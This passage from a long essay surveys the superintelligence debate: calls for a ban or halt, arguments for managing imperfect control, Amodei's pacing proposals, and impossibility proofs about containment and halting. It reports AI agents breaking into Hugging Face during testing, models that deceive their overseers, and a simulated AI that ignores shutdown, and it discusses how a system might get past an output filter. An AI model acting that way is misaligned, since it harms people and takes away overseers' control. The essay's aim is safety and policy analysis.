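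The Compton constant and Russell's ceiling aren't directly comparable, because one is about losing control and the other is about extinction. A company might show a one in 1,000 chance of losing control and argue that people would nearly always regain it. Russell told NDTV, in *Chernobyl-scale disaster warning in AI pioneer Stuart Russell's note to world*, that governments should "set acceptable levels of risk for each type of consequence". That would allow one limit for brief losses of control and a far stricter one for permanent loss.

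Russell sometimes talks as though even a very small risk would be too much. He told Whitworth that advanced AI is like a plane that carries the whole world and never lands, and that we can't board unless we are "absolutely sure" everyone has done their job. Taken literally, this would require a guarantee of safety. But in the same interview he said he thinks safe superintelligence "can be done", by a long and difficult path that the companies aren't following.

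In the meantime, Russell would require developers to prove that their systems won't do obviously unacceptable things, such as copying themselves, breaking into other computers, or giving away military secrets. He calls such proofs necessary but not sufficient. The agents that broke into Hugging Face would have failed the second requirement, but only a rule that applied before release could have stopped them.

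### From a letter to legislation

In 2026 the Labour peer Lord Hunt of Kings Heath asked the British government to lead efforts towards an international moratorium (*Why we need a moratorium on superintelligence research*). He pointed out that governments had agreed on nuclear arms and chemical weapons in difficult times, and that Britain had regulated in vitro fertilisation early. Andrea Miotti, who runs the campaign group ControlAI, wrote in September that governments should act now "instead of waiting for another warning shot" (*Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, 2026).

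In the same month, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in the US Congress. According to Common Dreams, a progressive news site, the bill would ban developing and deploying superintelligence, pause advanced AI development until federal safety regulations exist, and create a new agency to oversee the technology. Representative Yassamin Ansari has also called for a pause and a ban.

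The bill's condition for ending the pause differs from the one in the *Statement*. Congress could meet the bill's condition by passing regulations, even if no scientist thought advanced AI was safe.

### What would count as scientific consensus

The people who signed the *Statement* don't agree on what scientists would have to be convinced of. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, whom Hardin quotes, wants systems that are "fundamentally incapable of harming people". TheZvi, in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, says the risk should be "Not zero, but far lower", and doesn't think anyone can prove a superintelligence safe. The actor Stephen Fry says that superintelligence would by definition be beyond our control, in which case scientists have nothing to find out. A regulator would have to settle this question, even though a broad coalition can sign a one-sentence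 statement without doing so.

Ball doubts that safety can be shown, and told Tegmark that nobody can prove a negative. He said that aviation regulators ask a manufacturer to make positive statements about a plane's parts, such as that the turbine blades meet a certain standard, not to prove that the plane will never crash. He asked what the equivalent statements would be for a system that can do almost anything. Tegmark replied that regulators can ask for an overall figure, such as the average number of flight hours before a failure, and let the company work out how to achieve it.

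Tegmark's answer describes a good standard but doesn't show that anyone could meet it. Manufacturers can calculate how often a plane will fail because they know how its parts fail, and MIRI's complaint is that nobody has this kind of knowledge about AI. Supporters of a halt can reasonably reply that this is the developers' problem, and that companies' inability to say how dangerous their product is would hardly be a reason to let them build it.

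Ball also argued that researchers have to build at least large parts of a superintelligence to find out whether it is safe. A ban would then either stop this research or give one officially approved group a dangerous monopoly on it. Simeon, another commentator TheZvi mentions, replies that developers can prove safety before building. MIRI says the decisive experiment with the finished system might kill everybody, so it needs evidence from theory and from much weaker systems. But it also says that weaker systems don't show many of the problems, so much of the evidence would have to come from theory.

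MIRI would keep the halt at least until there is a scientific consensus that people can build superintelligence without destroying themselves. But it also says that a well-funded crash programme probably couldn't tell good solutions from deadly ones, because there are too few competent experts and too many people with a motive to oversell their own ideas. If that is true, a consensus could easily be wrong. MIRI's answer is that the work could take several generations of researchers, who would presumably become better judges of it over that time.

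### Whether the halt could become permanent

Germany suspended some of its nuclear power stations for three months in 2011, after the Fukushima accident. The suspension became part of a plan to close all the country's nuclear stations. *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause* gives this as an example of a temporary halt turning into a lasting one. It also describes a lasting halt in which building stays legal but regulators keep tightening the rules until hardly anyone can build. American nuclear capacity has barely grown since 1990, partly for that reason. A reader of TheZvi's post suspected that the *Statement* would have a similar effect, and asked whether any technology, from fire to the mobile phone, had ever met its two conditions.

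Ball said he would have kept quiet if the signatories had simply written that nobody should ever build superintelligence. The phrase "until proven safe" worried him because he couldn't see how research would continue under such a rule. This surprised Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee who signed, because he had assumed the conditions were there to make the text more acceptable to people like Ball.

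Yudkowsky and Soares don't want a permanent halt. In *Can a monitoring regime last forever?*, they guess that keeping humanity at its present level of technology for good would take draconian control of what people think and do. They want our descendants to explore the stars and become whatever they wish. For now, they expect enforcement to be fairly painless. In *Isn't this handing too much power to governments?*, they argue that because advanced AI needs huge numbers of specialised chips, governments could control it without intruding on ordinary people any more than they do to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. They admit that this may change if chips and algorithms keep improving, so they would also restrict research on both.

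Others favor a longer or less clearly defined halt. Tegmark told Ball that it would be better to build superintelligence safely in 20 years than to rush it in three. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, provides for a halt lasting decades. Anthony Aguirre, who runs the Future of Life Institute, wrote in *Close the gates to an inhuman future* (2023) that superhuman general AI should not be built now, and "perhaps not ever."

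A halt could become permanent in two ways, and only the second should trouble its supporters. The first is that nobody ever shows that superintelligence is safe, in which case supporters would say the halt ought to continue, whatever benefits people lose by waiting. The second is that somebody does show it, but the halt continues because opponents keep asking for more evidence or the public still objects. A limit fixed in advance, like Russell's, gives some protection against opponents raising their demands, since everyone would know what the developers had to show. It does not address public opposition, which under the *Statement* could keep the prohibition in place even if every scientist wanted to lift it.

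A treaty would also need some way to end. According to *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026), international law allows the parties to end a treaty at any time if they all consent, even if it has no exit clause. But a single government could then prolong the halt by refusing. To avoid that, the parties would have to specify at the start who decides whether superintelligence is safe, and rivals such as the United States and China would have to accept the same decision-maker.

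## The case for building with imperfect control and managing the risk

Someone can agree with Yampolskiy that nobody will ever guarantee control of a superintelligence and still disagree with him about what to do. In *The Impossibility of AI Containment*, Sawsan Haider argues from similar theorems that people can never have complete control, which would mean predicting everything an AI will do and making sure it meets its safety requirements in every possible situation. Haider concludes that researchers should stop pursuing complete control and spend their time, money and computing power on noticing when a system departs from its expected behaviour and on limiting the harm, accepting methods with "a small but non-zero error rate".

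Banks already manage card fraud this way. They can't prevent all of it, so they look out for suspicious purchases, such as petrol in Leeds and a watch in Manila within the hour, and freeze the card. Haider's equivalents for AI are tools that monitor a system while it runs, people who can step in, and formal verification, which means checking mathematically that software does what its specification requires. Each will miss some problems, but several together can be much safer than any one of them, provided they don't all miss the same problems.

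Freezing a card works because the thief can't unfreeze it. Haider's own paper gives reasons to doubt that people could stop a superintelligence this reliably. Haider describes a simulation in which an AI may ignore a shutdown command if its rewards give it too little incentive to obey, and warns that a system able to rewrite itself might begin to disregard human instructions. Haider doesn't estimate the error rate or say how small it would have to be.

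Haider is also advising people on what to do if superintelligence arrives, and hopes that early warnings will keep anyone from rushing to build it. The paper argues well that safety work is worth doing even without a guarantee. Someone who wants to build superintelligence still needs a reason to think that failures would be rare or recoverable.

### Slow adoption and resilience

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor object to treating AI as something like a separate species. They count electricity and the internet as "normal" too, so the word doesn't mean unimportant. They mean the title as a description of today's AI, a prediction about the foreseeable future, and advice about how to treat AI.

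The prediction depends on separating three stages that people often conflate. In slides based on the paper, Narayanan calls them invention, innovation and diffusion. A large language model is an invention, and a code editor built on one is an innovation because it turns the invention into a product. Diffusion, which usually takes longest, is the process of people adopting the product and changing how they work. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread through safety-critical fields such as medicine decades after it becomes technically capable of the work, because institutions and regulators limit how fast anyone can adopt it.

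If that is right, people will discover many of AI's faults while few lives depend on it. They can add safeguards in layers so that one failure doesn't become a disaster. They can also build resilience, the ability to absorb harm and recover, as a hospital does when it installs its own generator instead of relying on the power grid never to fail.

They therefore advise governments, as oliviahelens summarises in *AI is Not Normal Technology*, to make reducing uncertainty a leading goal and to rely on resilience against catastrophic risks. Drastic measures that assume superintelligence will be hard to control would make things worse if AI turns out to be normal technology. A ban, for example, might leave people with fewer defensive tools or put the technology in fewer hands. Supporters of a halt can't dismiss this drawback just by saying that safety comes first.

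The critic accepts that the advice may be correct but rejects the reasoning behind it. The LessWrong version of the criticism, *ai is not normal technology*, objects that initially gradual effects don't show that AI is continuous with earlier technologies. AI could spread slowly for years and still end up unlike anything before it.

Slow adoption also protects people only from harm that depends on adoption. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were still being tested, so the break-in didn't depend on anyone adopting them. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is therefore much more reassuring about a faulty medical system than about an AI system that escapes from its developer. Resilience would help in both cases, but only if the damage left people able to recover.

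### Guardrails that improve with the machines

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern AI, thinks people can make AI safe the way they made jet engines safe. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) used language models to reconstruct his reasoning from an interview on the Lex Fridman Podcast, so the argument below is a paraphrase.

LeCun expects superintelligence to arrive through a long series of slightly smarter systems. In his view, engineers will first build something as smart as a cat, give it guardrails, and improve the guardrails as they build smarter systems. Turbojets developed in a similar way. Engineers refined their designs over decades without starting from a general theory of safe turbojets, and the better engines were also the safer ones.

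He also doubts that AI would want to take over. Social animals have a drive to dominate, but developers have little reason to build one into a machine and good reasons to make it submissive. If some systems did go rogue, people could use the many well-behaved ones against them. A personal AI assistant, for example, could block another system's attempts at persuasion, as a spam filter blocks junk mail. He expects breakthroughs to spread too quickly for anyone to gain a lasting advantage, and he thinks people have always developed countermeasures to new dangers.

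This argument is stronger than simple optimism because it explains why failures might stay small and what would contain them. But each part could fail. MIRI argues that even without a drive to dominate, an AI might take control because that helped it with some other goal. Well-behaved systems could contain rogue ones only if they were numerous enough and about as capable. The writer Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, thinks other companies will struggle to catch up with OpenAI and Anthropic, which counts against LeCun's view that no one can stay ahead. If most of the capable systems came from two companies, they might also share the same faults.

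LeCun isn't confident about every kind of AI, either. He wants "objective-driven" systems, into which engineers could build explicit rules such as obeying humans. According to Koçak and colleagues, he says large language models can't be controlled in this way. The leading companies build their best-known systems on such models. His argument supports building objective-driven systems much more clearly than it supports what these companies are doing now.

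### Where the optimists and pessimists part

Koçak and her co-authors, who work at business schools, studied whether people who argue about AI risk disagree about facts, predictions or values. They collected transcripts of nearly all of the first 493 episodes of the Lex Fridman Podcast, up to March 2026. Two language models separately summarised what each guest said about AI and broke the arguments into premises, and a third compared their outputs and produced the final version. The models classified each premise as a claim about current facts, a forecast, a causal claim, a definition or a value judgement. They also added premises that speakers seemed to rely on but didn't state.

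This produced 209 conclusions about existential risk, of which 106 were pessimistic, 87 optimistic and 16 neutral. The models then paired every optimistic conclusion with every pessimistic one from a different speaker, and classified 82 percent of the 9,182 pairs as inconsistent. They traced these conflicts to "root" disagreements, which don't depend on any other disagreement between the two speakers.

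| Type of premise | Share of all premises | Share of root disagreements |
|---|---:|---:|
| Causes | 28.6% | 40.1% |
| Forecasts | 10.7% | 25.7% |
| Current facts | 38.6% | 19.0% |
| Values | 16.6% | 11.1% |

The two sides mostly disagreed about how things work and what will happen. They disagreed about current facts and values less often than one would expect from the number of such premises.

For one of the pairs, LeCun and Yampolskiy, the models found seven disagreements. Four had the same root, a forecast of whether AI will improve gradually enough for safety measures to keep up. The other two roots concerned recovery. LeCun thinks good AI systems could make even a catastrophic failure recoverable, and that the long history of countermeasures shows what to expect with AI. Yampolskiy thinks neither helps with a disaster that allows no second chance. Both men treat human extinction as unacceptable.

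Two doctoral students checked a sample of 200 extracted arguments and accepted 196 without reservation. This is good evidence that the models can reconstruct an argument, but weaker evidence that they correctly judged which premises conflict, because the students checked only the extraction. Values are also especially easy to miss, since speakers left about 43 percent of their value premises unstated and the models had to infer them.

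Yampolskiy and LeCun may have an unstated disagreement about values. In the models' reconstruction, Yampolskiy concludes that nobody can guarantee permanent safety, while LeCun concludes that the risks are exaggerated and manageable. Someone who agrees with Haider could accept Yampolskiy's conclusion and hope that LeCun is right. Two people can both find extinction unacceptable and still disagree about whether a one in a million chance of it is worth taking. The study is most useful for showing that Yampolskiy and LeCun disagree about more than values. If LeCun changed his mind about recovery, he would have much less reason to be relaxed about imperfect control.

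### Letting experience write the rules

Dean Ball, whose doubts about proving safety came up in the case for a halt, also argues that regulation should develop as people gain experience with a technology. In his debate with Tegmark on The Cognitive Revolution, he said that Americans usually build a technology, learn how it behaves in use, and deal with the first harms through lawsuits. Companies and experts then gradually agree on standards, and governments eventually write some of them into law. He thinks rules written before anyone has this experience tend to be unrealistic and burdensome.

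He gave the US Food and Drug Administration as an example. It judges a medicine by the average result in a large group, which made sense when scientists thought a disease was much the same in everyone. They now know that one person's cancer can differ greatly from another's, but the rules make it expensive to develop a treatment for a single patient. An AI regulator set up today might make mistaken ideas about AI just as hard to change.

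Ball also worries that such a regulator, though meant to prevent extinction, could block useful technology that had no chance of causing it. He wouldn't support a law that made the Supreme Court vote on each new model, but he said it wouldn't concern him if the judges considered only whether the model was likely to take over the world. He expects they would approve a future model that was brilliant at science and law. But he thinks a real regulator would also have to listen to people who stood to lose their jobs, and might reject the same model for that reason.

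He still supports some rules made in advance, such as requiring companies that synthesise genetic material to screen their orders, which would obstruct someone who had used AI to design a virus. He accepts that lawsuits are useless after extinction, and inadequate for any disaster that costs more than the company could pay.

Ball's own record shows how learning from experience can work. In 2024 he opposed a California bill on catastrophic AI risks, but said that a model capable of careful, step-by-step reasoning would change his mind about some of those risks. OpenAI released such a model, o1, around the time the governor vetoed the bill. Ball then raised his estimate of the danger from biological and cyber attacks, and the following year he supported a narrower bill. But a year's delay matters much more if AI is improving quickly.

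How long it is safe to wait before regulating also depends on how likely the worst outcome is. Ball put the chance of an AI takeover that kills huge numbers of people at around 0.01 percent, though he later said he had made the figure up on the spot. If the risk is that low, the harm from bad regulation could easily seem more pressing. Tegmark thinks that without regulation, loss of control is far more likely than not, and he would find Ball's willingness to wait reckless.

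### Surviving the lesson

Tegmark's reply to Ball applies to anyone who hopes to learn from imperfect control. He agrees that learning from mistakes worked for fire and cars. After car crashes, people introduced seat belts, traffic lights and speed limits. But he thinks this method stops working once a technology is so powerful that even one mistake is too many. Countries don't let shops sell hydrogen bombs while waiting to see whether a law is needed. He puts superintelligence in the same category, because a mistake might leave nobody to learn from it.

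The main objection to this position is that we might not recover from an advanced AI's first serious failure. People can raise this objection without demanding a guarantee of safety. They could accept occasional failures in a power grid or an aircraft engine and still refuse to experiment with advanced AI.

Ball's main answer is that the runaway scenario is unlikely. He argues that people have always used technology to improve technology, such as using iron tools to make more and better iron, and none of it ran out of control. He also thinks forecasters underrate society's ability to adapt. Someone who had seen today's AI tools five years earlier, he said, would have expected ruined elections and no more software engineers. Tegmark replied that people have always been part of the process and have slowed it down. Without them, he expects something closer to the chain reaction in a nuclear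 bomb. Past examples can't settle the disagreement, because nobody has yet built a machine that can do without people altogether.

Ball also suspects that the leading companies would hold back a model that looked likely to overthrow the government. Tegmark agrees, but points out that they might not know a model posed that risk. The makers of thalidomide presumably wouldn't have sold it if they had known it caused birth defects.

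The best reply is that smaller failures will come first, so people may not have to learn from the worst one. Dario Amodei (2026), who runs Anthropic, draws this kind of lesson from the Hugging Face incident in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He thinks more capable agents of the same kind could have caused catastrophic damage. Nobody was hurt, and developers can now study what went wrong. MIRI would reply that strong systems will have faults that weak ones never show.

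Even if the lessons carry over, people have to learn them in time. Amodei worries that within six to 12 months of his September essay, a group of agents like these could take over the entire internet. Learning from small failures will not work if the next failure is much larger and happens before anyone has finished studying the last one. People who want to build superintelligence therefore have their own reason to slow down.

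### Slowing down in order to build

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, from November 2026, Amodei argues that the risks of building AI depend on how developers train, test and protect their systems, and are not fixed like the odds in a roll of the dice. He writes that developers can never reduce the risks to zero, but "with the right choices, we can make them very small." If careful work lowers the risks but takes time, a developer who believes this should be willing to go more slowly.

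Amodei says the idea of a pause "made little sense" in 2023, because studying the models of that period was like trying to learn human psychology from bacteria. Models can now deceive people and act for themselves, which gives researchers something useful to study. He now believes that an extra year or two spent on alignment could greatly reduce the chance of something going seriously wrong.

His September essay proposed three steps. First, independent evaluators would work inside each leading company, with access like that of employees. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the speed of progress, with help from governments where the law made this difficult. Third, democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones. Anthropic immediately committed to the first step, and Sam Altman said OpenAI, which he runs, would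 do the same, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*.

The governments were less willing. Alberto reports that President Trump rejected a slowdown, saying "whoever wins AI wins", while the Chinese newspaper Global Times called it an attempt to hold China back. Governments would have to commit to less under an agreement to slow down than under a permanent ban, but each would still have to trust that the others were slowing down too.

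In November, Amodei set out principles for legislation. Companies would have to assess the risks before they trained a new leading model or used it internally, and accept outside testing. They would then wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve the next one. Officials could extend that wait and block the training or use of a model that fell short of the safety standard for its abilities, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026). Companies that followed the rules would still be liable for harm caused by their carelessness.

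Amodei's proposal is closer to the case for a halt than his language suggests. He calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build advanced AI first and he thinks people can build it safely. But if officials set the standard as strictly as Russell would, and no company could meet it, Amodei's law would stop the most advanced work. The two positions differ mainly in how they handle uncertainty. Uncertainty is enough to keep the prohibition in the *Statement on Superintelligence* in place, while its effect under Amodei's proposal depends on what the standard requires a company to show.

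### Who decides when to stop

Developers have already made conditional promises like this. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy requires stronger safeguards as its models become more capable and dangerous. It used to include a promise to pause development if those safeguards weren't adequate. Anthropic dropped that promise in February 2026, and Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Amodei now writes that if Anthropic stopped believing it could build AI safely, "we would stop".

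A company that abandons such a promise because of competition gives everyone else a good reason to want a law. It also gives other companies an argument they can use, since each can say it would stop if its rivals did.

OpenAI has paused training even though it intends to build more powerful AI. According to Axios, the company announced in August 2026 that it had suspended some training of its latest models for two weeks. After further incidents in September, it again paused training of its most capable models, and the Associated Press reported that it would resume only when it was confident that it had additional safeguards. OpenAI itself chose the conditions for resuming and will decide when it has met them.

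In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) questions whether the AI industry should police itself at all. He agrees with Amodei that commercial pressure can make companies more reckless. But he points out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to go public when Amodei, its chief executive, called for everyone to slow down. Even if the company's motives were sincere, self-policing would still be a poor way to decide how much risk other people should bear. Outside evaluators help if somebody can act on what they find.

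Others think that slowing down isn't enough. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, TheZvi objects that Amodei asserts without argument that good management and moderate caution can reduce the risk to an acceptable level. He grants that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems, but he thinks even the industry's best practices are badly inadequate for what comes next. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) reports that Representative Greg Casar responded to the November essay by calling again for a ban on AI "too powerful for humans to control". It also describes continuing warnings from people in the industry who fear that their newest models are becoming too powerful to control and able to trick the humans who oversee them.

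Anthropic has begun to follow some of Amodei's principles voluntarily. It will try waiting 14 days before it uses a new leading model to improve the next one, though he wants the law to require 60 to 90 days. According to Mynavi News, it has moved dozens of technical staff to safety and related work and is moving more than 100 others. It also postponed the main training of its next model from November 2026 to January 2027 to improve security and alignment, while continuing smaller research projects. It says it will wait longer if the improvements aren't good enough by January.

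## What probability of failure the impossibility results establish

Amodei believes that careful work can make the risks of advanced AI very small, while Yampolskiy believes that disaster is almost guaranteed. A mathematical proof could in principle settle this, because it wouldn't depend on anyone's optimism or pessimism. Computer scientists have impossibility results that bear on AI, which prove that no method can do a given task in every case the assumptions cover. *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021), which attracted a lot of press attention, proves that no checker can correctly determine, for every possible program, whether running it would harm people.

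### Programs that never stop

The proof relies on a discovery Alan Turing made in 1936. Some programs finish, such as one that counts down from ten to zero. Others run forever, such as one that keeps adding one to a number. It isn't always easy to tell which kind a program is. For example, a program could go through the even numbers from four upwards and stop if it finds one that isn't the sum of two primes. Goldbach's conjecture, which dates from 1742, is that no such number exists. Nobody has proved or disproved it, so nobody knows whether the program would ever stop.

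Running a program may not show whether it will ever stop, because a program that hasn't stopped after a year might still stop tomorrow. The halting problem is the task of building a checker that can always determine correctly, in a finite time, whether any given program will stop on a given input. Turing proved that this is impossible.

Suppose we have such a checker. We can then write a contrary program that takes the text of any program and uses the checker to predict whether that program would stop when given its own text. The contrary program runs forever if the checker predicts that the program will stop, and stops if the checker predicts that it will run forever. When we give the contrary program its own text, it does the opposite of what the checker predicts for it, so the checker isn't always right.

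### A checker for harm

The checker that Alfonseca and colleagues consider reads a program and its input, which for a superintelligence would be the state of the world, and says whether running the program would harm humans. A controller then lets the program run only if the answer is no. To show that the checker can't always be right, they build a program that does two things in order:

1. It runs some other computation, sealed off from the outside world.
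2. If that computation finishes, it does something that harms humans.

A program that runs a harmless computation and then does something harmful will cause harm only if the computation stops. We could use a checker that was right about every program of this kind to determine whether any computation stops. That would solve the halting problem, which is impossible, so no such checker exists.

If the sealed-off computation searches for an exception to Goldbach's conjecture, the program does harm only if the conjecture is false. A perfect harm checker would therefore have to determine whether the conjecture is true, which mathematicians have failed to do for nearly three centuries.

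The proof is sound, but it doesn't depend on intelligence, which the Goldbach program lacks. Alfonseca and colleagues separately assume that a superintelligent machine must be able to simulate any program, and they infer that no single algorithm can solve the problem of containing such a machine in every case.

The practical consequence they describe is much milder than their title. In the best case, they write, people judging whether a machine is harmful will face "an arbitrarily small, yet positive, error rate", which could be one mistake in a trillion.

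Strictly, the theorem doesn't even establish that the probability of failure is positive. It covers infinitely many programs, but people will only build a finite number of AI systems. For any finite list of programs, there is a table of correct answers, and a checker that used the table would never be wrong about those programs. *Asymptotic Proportion of Hard Instances of the Halting Problem* (Valmari, 2013) makes this point about halting and adds that we don't necessarily know which table is correct. Someone would still have to work out the answers, and the theorem doesn't establish whether they could.

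### Checkers that can decline

The contrary program defeats a checker that must always answer yes or no, but not one that can also answer "I don't know". *Turing machines deciders, part I* (Blanchard, Deka and colleagues, 2025) describes several checkers of the second kind. Each recognises a particular kind of endless behaviour and answers "unknown" when it can't decide.

Valmari shows that every checker of this sort must decline infinitely many programs, but no program is one that all checkers must decline. If a checker declines a program, somebody can in principle make a new checker with the right answer for that program built in. The new checker will decline some other program, and so on without end. The fact that every checker must decline some programs therefore doesn't imply that all of them must decline a particular AI system.

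Alfonseca and colleagues use a puzzle about Turing machines to illustrate the difficulty. Turing machines are simple imaginary computers that read and write symbols on a tape. Among the machines with a given number of internal states, the "busy beaver" is the one that writes the most symbols before it stops. Identifying it requires knowing which machines never stop. In 2021 people knew this only for machines with up to four states, and about 40 five-state machines were unresolved. One expert had predicted in 1990 that nobody would ever prove the five-state answer.

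An online collaboration proved the fifth Busy Beaver value in 2024. Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues (2025) report in *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value* that most contributors had no academic post. They settled whether each of 181,385,789 machines stops, mostly by running the machines through a series of specialised checkers. The checkers failed on thirteen machines, which needed individual proofs. One of the thirteen falls into a repeating loop only after more than 10<sup>51</sup> steps.

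So people can completely solve an undecidable problem for a large class of programs. But the search took about 40 years, and the machines were tiny. Blanchard and colleagues believe that some six-state machines already pose hard mathematical problems, and Alfonseca and colleagues reasonably conclude that a superintelligence would be harder to check than a busy beaver. However, the collaboration had to deal with every five-state machine, including the ones hardest to analyze, whereas a developer can choose a design partly because it is easy to check.

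### A thousand designs

Suppose a company has 1,000 designs for an AI system and a checker that clears a design only when it has found a proof of safety. The checker clears 900 of them but not the other 100, which is consistent with the theorem. Within the mathematical model that the proofs use, all 900 cleared designs are safe, and a company that builds only those designs has no chance of causing harm.

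If the company ignores the checker and picks one of the 1,000 designs at random, its chance of picking an unsafe one is between 0 and 10 percent, depending on how many of the 100 declined designs are unsafe. The theorem doesn't determine that number. It would also hold if the checker had cleared three designs and declined 997. As Valmari notes, a checker that always answers "I don't know" is never wrong, but it is useless.

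The example leaves out most of what makes the real problem hard, including the need to define harm. Alfonseca and colleagues assume that people can do this in a precise programming language. Suppose the company's definition omits a kind of harm that nine of the 900 cleared designs would cause. If the company picks a cleared design at random, it has a 1 percent chance of causing that harm, even though every proof is correct.

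The proofs also describe an ideal machine in a model of the world. Real hardware breaks, and operators can make mistakes or be deceived. A proof that accounts for this needs assumptions about physics and people, some of which may be false.

Finally, the 900 cleared designs might all be pocket calculators, while every design that could help cure a disease is among the 100 the checker declined. Alfonseca and colleagues expect something like this. They say that formal verification works only for very restricted programs and inputs, such as those for scheduling trains, and that a machine able to help with epidemics or climate change could not work under such restrictions. They may well be right, but this is a judgement about which designs would be useful, and it doesn't follow from their theorem.

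### How common the hard cases are

A more detailed theorem might do better by giving the share of all programs on which a checker must fail. Valmari surveys attempts to find this share for the halting problem. The answers vary widely because they depend on the notation used to write the programs.

*The halting problem is decidable on a set of asymptotic probability one* proves the most encouraging result. For Turing machines whose tape has a left-hand end, a checker can correctly decide whether a machine halts for a share of machines that approaches 100 percent as the number of states grows. The reason is a little disappointing, since nearly all randomly chosen machines run off that end before they do anything interesting.

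Some other languages let programs carry very densely packed data. For one version of the halting problem in these languages, every checker must decline at least a fixed share of programs once the programs are large enough. This minimum is the same for all checkers, so a better design cannot lower it.

Valmari also invents a variant of C++ to show how easily someone could manipulate the figure. In this variant, a program stops immediately unless the first half of its text is blank. People can still write any C++ program in the variant by putting enough spaces in front. But almost every possible program in the variant stops at once, so a checker can easily be right about nearly all of them. Valmari points out that this gives no information about how hard it is to check interesting programs.

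These figures are shares of all possible programs. Developers don't choose from those programs at random, so the figures don't give the probability that their system will fail. A program that a checker can't decide about may also be harmless.

### Building something that people can check

Soon after Alfonseca and colleagues' paper appeared, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at the University of Cambridge published *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021). The reply accepts the theorem but denies that it makes AI safety impossible. The theorem is about arbitrary programs, while engineers work on particular ones. A program that prints "I am not dangerous" and then stops is easy to predict. Similarly, no procedure can prove or disprove every mathematical statement, but Pythagoras' theorem still has a proof.

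CSER recognises that Alfonseca and colleagues tried to close this gap by assuming that a superintelligence can run any program. It replies that engineers could build an AI that doesn't run arbitrary programs, and that such an AI could still do well at every task people face. A person with a pencil and enough paper could also work through any program, but people don't choose what to do arbitrarily.

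Alfonseca and colleagues could answer that useful AI systems write and run new programs that nobody can list in advance. This is a good reason to expect trouble in practice, but developers could require a system to run only the programs that a checker had cleared. That might make the system less useful, so the question is again whether the useful designs are among the 900. CSER itself says that complex programs may be unpredictable in practice and have unintended consequences, and calls this a great potential source of risk.

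Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024), in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, go further by describing how people might build systems they can check. They first prove a similar impossibility result, that no program can decide, for every AI model, whether its outputs will always satisfy a "judge", a function that accepts or rejects each output. They then suggest starting with a few operations proved safe and combining them only in ways proved to preserve safety. Any system built this way is also safe, and there are infinitely many such systems.

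They also want the systems always to stop. An ordinary neural network does, because it computes each output in a fixed number of simple steps, such as additions and multiplications. If its input has a fixed length, somebody could in principle try every possible input and see whether the judge accepts the results. Nobody could do this in practice, because even a 300-bit input, enough for about 38 characters of text, has more possible values than there are atoms in the observable universe.

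Their more practical suggestion is a filter. The judge examines each output before it leaves the system, and the system replaces any rejected output with a harmless stock answer. This works for any model that always stops, even if nobody understands the model. If its assumptions hold, the filter provides the guarantee that people sometimes say Turing ruled out.

The assumptions are demanding, however. Someone has to write the judge, which Melo and colleagues call the main difficulty. An AI agent also runs its model in a loop, which may never end even if each step does. To prevent this, they propose a counter that forces the agent to stop after a set number of steps. Even then, a judge that looks at one output at a time could approve a hundred steps that each look harmless but together do harm. They note that a system that always stops isn't necessarily aligned, but that people can in principle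 find out whether it is.

With such a filter, the probability of failure is mostly the probability that the judge accepts something it should have rejected. That depends on who wrote the judge and how good the system is at getting around it, and Turing's proof provides no information about either.

### Whether unpredictable means dangerous

Yampolskiy notes that the proof by Alfonseca and colleagues covers only arbitrary programs. He has two arguments that might connect impossibility with a high probability of failure. The first is in *Unpredictability of AI* (2019), which claims to prove that nobody can "precisely and consistently" predict what a smarter-than-human system will do, even if they know its final goals.

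The proof is by contradiction. If a person could accurately predict a superintelligence's decisions, that person could make the same decisions and would be as intelligent as the superintelligence. But a superintelligence is by definition more intelligent than any person, so nobody can accurately predict its decisions.

This seems right about a person who predicts every decision by thinking it through, but it is less convincing about people who have tools. I can predict exactly what a calculator will show for 7,391 times 8,264 by entering the same multiplication into a second calculator, without getting any better at arithmetic. The equivalent for a superintelligence would be to run a second copy of it in the same circumstances, which could itself be dangerous.

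The proof also doesn't cover predictions that leave out the details. Someone who could predict every move of the chess program Stockfish could play as well as Stockfish. A beginner can't predict every move, but can confidently predict that Stockfish will win and that it won't move a rook diagonally. Yampolskiy acknowledges that unpredictability doesn't rule out statistical predictions that are better than random, though he says it limits how good they can be, especially for predictions about a superintelligence in unfamiliar situations.

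A defender of Yampolskiy could reply that the beginner's first prediction is the problem. We can expect a superintelligence to get what it wants, which is bad if it wants the wrong thing. Even if it wants the right thing, its methods may cause harm, and people can't approve methods they can't foresee. This is a good argument against relying on people to review a superintelligence's plans one by one.

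But people know that Stockfish won't move a rook diagonally, because programmers wrote the rules of chess into it without having to foresee a single game. We don't know whether anyone could write comparable rules into a superintelligence, which is a much harder problem because the world has no list of legal moves. The proof doesn't settle this. It shows at most that an unaided person has no chance of predicting every decision a superintelligence makes, and it doesn't establish how likely any of those decisions is to do harm.

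### Whether the first general AI is a random draw

Yampolskiy's second argument builds on his conference calculation, which leaves about a 91 percent chance that someone who isn't focused on safety will build the first artificial general intelligence. In that case, he says, we will face an arbitrary AI from among those easiest to make, and the theorems about arbitrary programs will matter in practice. He thinks safe designs are a tiny minority of the infinitely many possible designs, so our chances of getting a safe one by luck are "infinitely small".

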